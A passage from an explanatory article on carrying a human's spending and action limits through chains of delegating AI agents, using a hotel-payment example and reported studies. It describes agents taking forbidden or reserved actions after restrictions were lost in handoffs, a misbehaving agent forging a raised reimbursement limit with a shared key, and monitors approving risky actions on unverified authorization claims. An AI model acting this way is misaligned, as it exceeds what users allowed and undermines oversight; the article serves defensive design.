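If the planner mistakenly adds "at most 4,000 euros" at step 2, the original limit of 400 euros still applies. The bank enforces the combined limits without knowing which agents handled the token or trusting any of them.

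This works because the service that issues the credential also checks it. A different bank would have to consult the issuer or use public-key signatures. Adding restrictions later also can't correct a poorly chosen initial scope. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that cryptography can prevent later holders from expanding a permission, but a model may have chosen the initial scope.

Lee and Lee's design for sharing data between organizations handles expiry and cancellation differently. A subagent presents evidence of who it is and who delegated to it, but the evidence doesn't contain any rights. The data owner's system works out the rights from the current agreement each time. Old evidence therefore gives a subagent only the rights the agreement grants today, and none if the owner has canceled the agreement. The system also counts the signatures to determine the number of handovers,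 so a subagent can't misreport its depth.

### How 120 euros became 9,000

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests what such evidence can establish, using a synthetic health insurance claim. A client program's reimbursement request passed through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The test used Agent2Agent, a common protocol for communication between agents.

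They ran the same workflow in four configurations. The first had no extra protection. The second required each caller to sign information about itself. The third added evidence of the authorization, including the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the treatment and the permitted action. The fourth also required each agent to sign the request it sent, so the receiver could tell whether anyone had changed it.

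The researchers then tried 15 kinds of interference:

| Type of interference | Conditions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the sender | 1 | 1 |
| Changing the request's text, the caller's information or the attached evidence | 3 | 3 |
| Changing the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or action | 5 | 5 |
| Adding an unexpected agent or changing the destination | 2 | 2 |
| Widening the scope between two agents | 1 | 0 |
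| Reusing an old request or old evidence, or presenting expired evidence | 3 | 3 |

The researchers widened the scope that the patient's agent gave the hospital's agent by adding permission to approve reimbursements. The system accepted the change because it only checked whether the right agents appeared in the right order and the path ended at the insurer. It didn't check that the new scope fell within the old one, as narrowing requires ($G_i \subseteq G_{i-1}$). The researchers tested the path check by itself, so an outsider without the right key couldn't necessarily have exploited this in the full system.

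The full configuration took a median of 5.11 milliseconds to process a request. The data came to 3,870 bytes, compared with 513 without protection, and the evidence of authorization accounted for 1,897 bytes of the increase. These figures leave out network delays, but they suggest that processing speed is not a serious objection to checking the origin.

In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had the keys that a legitimate participant would have but was set up to misbehave. It changed the maximum reimbursement from 120 euros to 9,000, updated the evidence to match, and signed a new request under its own name. Every check passed, and the insurer's agent accepted the request.

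The evidence had a valid seal, but every participant that created or checked evidence had the same secret key. The seal was an HMAC, as in a macaroon:

$$\tau=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(E),$$

where $E$ is the evidence. In the macaroon, only the bank knows $K$. Here the hospital's agent knew it too, so it could seal the 9,000 as easily as the patient's agent had sealed the 120. A valid $\tau$ proved that somebody with the key had made it, but it couldn't prove which participant or whether the amount was still the original one.

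A signature from the patient's agent would have solved this, as long as no other agent had the private key. The hospital's agent could then have read and checked the amount of 120 euros, but couldn't have signed a different one. Donno and colleagues also suggest separate signed statements for each handover, or credentials whose permissions an intermediary can narrow but not widen.

HDP could have the same weakness if someone deployed it carelessly. Its first version signs every hop with the issuer's private key. If agents had to ask the issuer to sign, the original scope would be safe, though the signature wouldn't prove which agent had made the hop. But if agents received the key and signed for themselves, any of them could create a new record with a higher limit.

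Even an unforgeable signature proves only what the signer recorded. In the NTNU prototype, the patient's agent wrote the authorization, so its signature would have covered only the agent's own account of what the patient wanted. If Mara's planner mistakenly signs "4,000 euros", the payment agent receives a valid signature on the wrong limit. Her limit has to be recorded before the planner can restate it, for example in a form she confirms on her phone.

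Requiring more than one signer makes deliberate forgery harder. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measure this by counting how many signers an attacker would have to control. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every group whose joint signatures suffice, the number is

$$\kappa=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}|Q| .$$

The number is one if any single signer is enough, and two if the rule requires any two out of three. It applies only if each signer controls its own key, so it wouldn't help in the NTNU system, where one key served everyone.

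### Subagents that receive only text

Most subagents in today's products have no signed record. They learn about the task from a prompt that another agent wrote, and those prompts leave things out.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents. In one of its setups, a coordinating agent describes the work to a coding subagent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the coordinator never passed on a detail that it had and the subagent needed. This count is a minimum because it excludes details that arrived too late. The losses were most common on a compliance review task, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the rest averaged 0.44.

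More handovers can increase the loss. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied agents that had to work out rules and then write them down for a successor. All six models lost information, and most of the loss came from summarizing summaries rather than from summarizing once. The agents had discovered these rules themselves, so the result may not apply to an explicit figure like "400 euros", but it probably applies to what the planner infers from "sort out my trip".

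Agents can also weaken a prohibition as they pass it on, even if they leave it in the text. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer who notes that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. In its handoff, the next agent calls the approval a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The agent that receives the handoff acknowledges that approval is missing but tries to send the document anyway.

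In the main test, a reviewer correctly identified the missing approval in every case. After several rounds of compression, 97.2 percent of the handoffs no longer described the missing approval as a barrier, and the last agent chose a forbidden action 31.9 percent of the time. When the handoff left the next agent to sort out the approval, the barrier weakened less often (76.7 percent), but the rate of forbidden actions rose to 60.8 percent.

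The researchers then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and gave each to two agents. Forbidden actions occurred 85.2 percent of the time. When they restored the full description of the barrier, including who could approve the action and what to do meanwhile, the rate fell to zero. These results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because the last agent was told to treat the handoff as authoritative.

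### Where the human's limit disappears

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between checking the original request and passing limits down a chain. The researchers wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user asked for some work but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent had to draft a referral letter but not fax it, although it could see the fax tool. The tasks involved no attackers or malicious instructions.

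Single agents performed a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7 percent. In hierarchies, where supervisors passed work down to other agents, the rate was 11.7 percent. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7 percent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 percent with three. Hierarchies also completed more of the required work, at 97.1 percent of tasks versus 86.1 percent for the equal networks, so a company might well choose them without noticing the extra violations.

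More than seven in ten losses of the user's restriction happened at the first handover, whatever the depth. Deeper hierarchies mostly created more opportunities to act on a restriction that had already gone missing. (They also involved more handovers and tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the whole increase.)

Using a more capable planner didn't solve this. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran every agent in a hierarchy, the system often lost the restriction but performed reserved actions in only 1.0 percent of tasks. When Sol directed subagents running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9 percent. Sol had usually avoided reserved actions at the last step even when the restriction was lost, and Nano did so less often. Companies have a reason to combine models this way because it costs less.

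The researchers tested two defenses. In both, a separate agent first read the user's request and set a policy on which tools the request permitted. In one defense, a monitor compared every action with that original policy. In the other, each agent passed down a copy of the policy, which it could narrow but not widen.

Checking the original policy reduced reserved actions in every combination of models, but didn't eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5 percent of the calls that the task required. Passing a narrowing policy down the chain eliminated reserved actions, but it blocked up to 54.5 percent of required calls and cut task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't predict what later agents would need, so they narrowed the policy too much.

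This is good evidence for keeping the human's limit outside the chain, at least when language models do the narrowing. It isn't evidence against a macaroon with "at most 400 euros" written into it, because keeping that restriction requires no prediction. The test also automatically approved any action that the monitor referred to the user, so checking the original request could take longer with a real user who was slow to answer.

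### Believing a caller about what the human approved

The message "Mara has approved this" gives a subagent information but does not necessarily give it permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* applies this distinction to anything an agent reads. For example, a trusted directory can help identify the right recipient of a report, but it can't authorize sending it. Anthropic's constitution also advises caution about relayed approvals. Models vary a great deal in whether they exercise this caution.

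Zhu and colleagues gave three models false, unsigned claims that something had been approved. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the protected action, Nemotron 3 Super chose it in 50.0 percent of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick in 98.3 percent. Since the models couldn't see whether the claim was true, this measures how readily they accepted an unsupported claim, not how well they detected lies.

Better credentials for the messenger don't necessarily help. In another of their tests, adding authenticated delegation to a claim made Claude choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, and about as much more often when it was true. The credentials made the model more willing to act but no better at telling when it should.

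In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied how losing one qualification affects a safety monitor's approvals. Models acting as monitors saw a risky request with a note that another agent had asserted authorization, marked "unverified". In a second version, the note read only "this action is authorized". The table gives the percentage of risky actions that some of the monitors approved.

| Monitor | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified |
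|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 60 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 99.5 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6 | 98.5 | 100 |

Without the mark, these monitors treated a mere claim of authorization almost exactly like a verified one. Some other monitors ignored the mark. Qwen2.5 3B, for example, approved 4 percent of the actions when nobody claimed authorization and 99 percent when somebody did, even when the claim was marked "unverified".

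Models can drop the mark by accident. When ordinary models compressed the notes for storage, 36 to 90 percent of the notes no longer recorded that nobody had verified the authorization. In a complete chain with a summarizer, a memory and a monitor, the monitors approved 57 to 81 percent of risky actions. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims helped some models but made others refuse legitimate requests. Hu therefore recommends carrying the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that no model can rewrite it.

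Most of the models in Hu's test are small or old, and newer ones can do much better with clear permissions. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), recent models from three companies carried out none of 300 denied operations and completed 293 of 300 approved ones. Several of the seven failures happened because the model asked again about something the user had already approved. Respecting an explicit decision seems easier for these models than judging another agent's report of one.

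*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied how much agents trusted one another across 19 kinds of scenario. Greater trust improved task success but also led agents to reveal more information than the task needed. Making agents more suspicious will therefore probably reduce task success somewhat.

A check outside the model avoids much of this tradeoff. When Zhu and colleagues supplied invalid proofs of approval, Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in more than half of the cases. The tool verified the proofs itself and rejected every request. The design guaranteed this result, but it shows that a subagent can be fooled without causing an unauthorized payment. The tool would still have accepted a false claim with a valid proof.

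### What to do when the origin is unknown

A payment agent given only the figure "4,000" can rely on the booking agent, limit itself to reversible actions, or ask for better evidence. Each is reasonable in some situations.

Suppose the agent puts the chance that the payment exceeds the human's authorization at $p$, and that such a payment would cause an unrecoverable loss of $L$. If asking would cost $c$ in delay and attention, relying on the caller is cheaper only when

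$$pL<c .$$

If there is a 1 percent chance that Mara allowed only 400 euros, a nonrefundable payment of 4,000 risks 3,600 euros that she never agreed to spend. The expected loss is 36 euros, which justifies sending her a short message, whereas a hotel search doesn't. The agent's estimate of $p$ will be rough, but a large enough $L$ can justify the message anyway.

Limiting the agent to reversible acts keeps $L$ small. For example, it could book a room with free cancellation until Friday while it waits for evidence. This limit would have prevented most of the violations Xu and colleagues were looking for, because 99.0 percent of the actions their users reserved were irreversible. The agents could still have done most of the required work, which was largely preparation.

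But an act is only reversible in practice if somebody notices the problem in time. If nobody looks at the booking before Friday, Mara pays for the room. Sharing her address isn't reversible even if the recipient promises to delete it. An action can also be harmless by itself and still be the last step in something the user forbade, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. The paper's proposed approval screen therefore shows the combined consequence of the pending action and earlier ones.

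Asking is the best option when the loss would be large and permanent, but the question has to reach someone who knows the answer. The booking agent can only repeat the 4,000, and even the planner may confirm it if it has forgotten the original conversation. Warnings can also fail on their way up. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that rejected its subagent's publication date for a novel because it remembered a different one. (The subagent was right.)

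The payment agent should therefore ask Mara directly or check a record she made herself. It can do this through a relay that can reach her, without learning her name. If neither is available, it should refuse a large nonrefundable payment and report why.

When Sun and colleagues prompted agents to request human approval, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero, although the handoffs remained as damaged as before. Agents can also recover well from a refusal. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a tool denied 257 requests and gave the models the correct approval status, and the models chose a safe next step every time.

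Claude Code's auto mode checks whether a delegated task matches the user's intent before the subagent starts (InfoQ, 2026), when the human's words are most likely to be available. Anthropic says this check can block the handover, while another check on the subagent's return can only issue a warning. The early check makes sense because the first handover often loses the user's restriction.

Auto mode also blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. This approach both limits the agent and consults the user, but it depends on the user being reachable.

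### The privacy cost of the human's own words

Passing Mara's original request to every subagent would prevent some misunderstandings but also give every subagent information it doesn't need. Suppose she wrote, "Find me a hotel near the fertility clinic, up to 400 euros, and don't tell my employer." The payment agent needs only the hotel, the 400-euro limit and perhaps an expiry date. Canceling the trip would stop the payment, but it wouldn't erase the mention of the clinic from every agent that had received her request.

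HDP reduces the exposure by allowing an opaque identifier in place of a name or email address, but its tokens aren't encrypted, so any agent that receives one can read the statement of intent. An agent also can't remove the person's details before passing the token on without breaking the original signature. A token shortened this way is useful for audits, but nobody can verify it. The issuer therefore has to decide what to leave out before signing.

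An opaque identifier also has to change between tasks. If Mara is "customer 8841" on every trip, a travel site can link her clinic visits to one another without knowing her name, and one booking that reveals her name will identify her in all the others.

OAuth token exchange allows tokens that represent an anonymous or pseudonymous user, and the IETF standard recommends including only the minimum necessary data. The draft by Prasad and colleagues allows disclosure of the full path of agents, part of it, or only the actor. Limiting disclosure would protect a travel site that wants to keep its suppliers confidential and a customer whose choice of agents reveals something about her.

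When a limit fits into a few fields, a signed record can leave out the human's words. "One hotel, at most 400 euros, until Friday" is enough for the payment agent. The booking agent may need more, because "quiet" and "near the clinic" affect which hotel it should choose. It could receive a list of acceptable streets without the reason for them.

A vague request is harder to reduce in this way, because somebody has to interpret what it covers. One possible compromise, modeled on the monitor that checked the original policy in *MasDrift*, is a single trusted service that could read Mara's request, keep it private, and tell subagents whether specific actions are allowed, such as paying 300 euros to a particular hotel. It could also stop approving actions as soon as she cancels. But it would receive information about every step of her trip, and if it went offline, her agents would have to wait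 or rely on what their callers told them.
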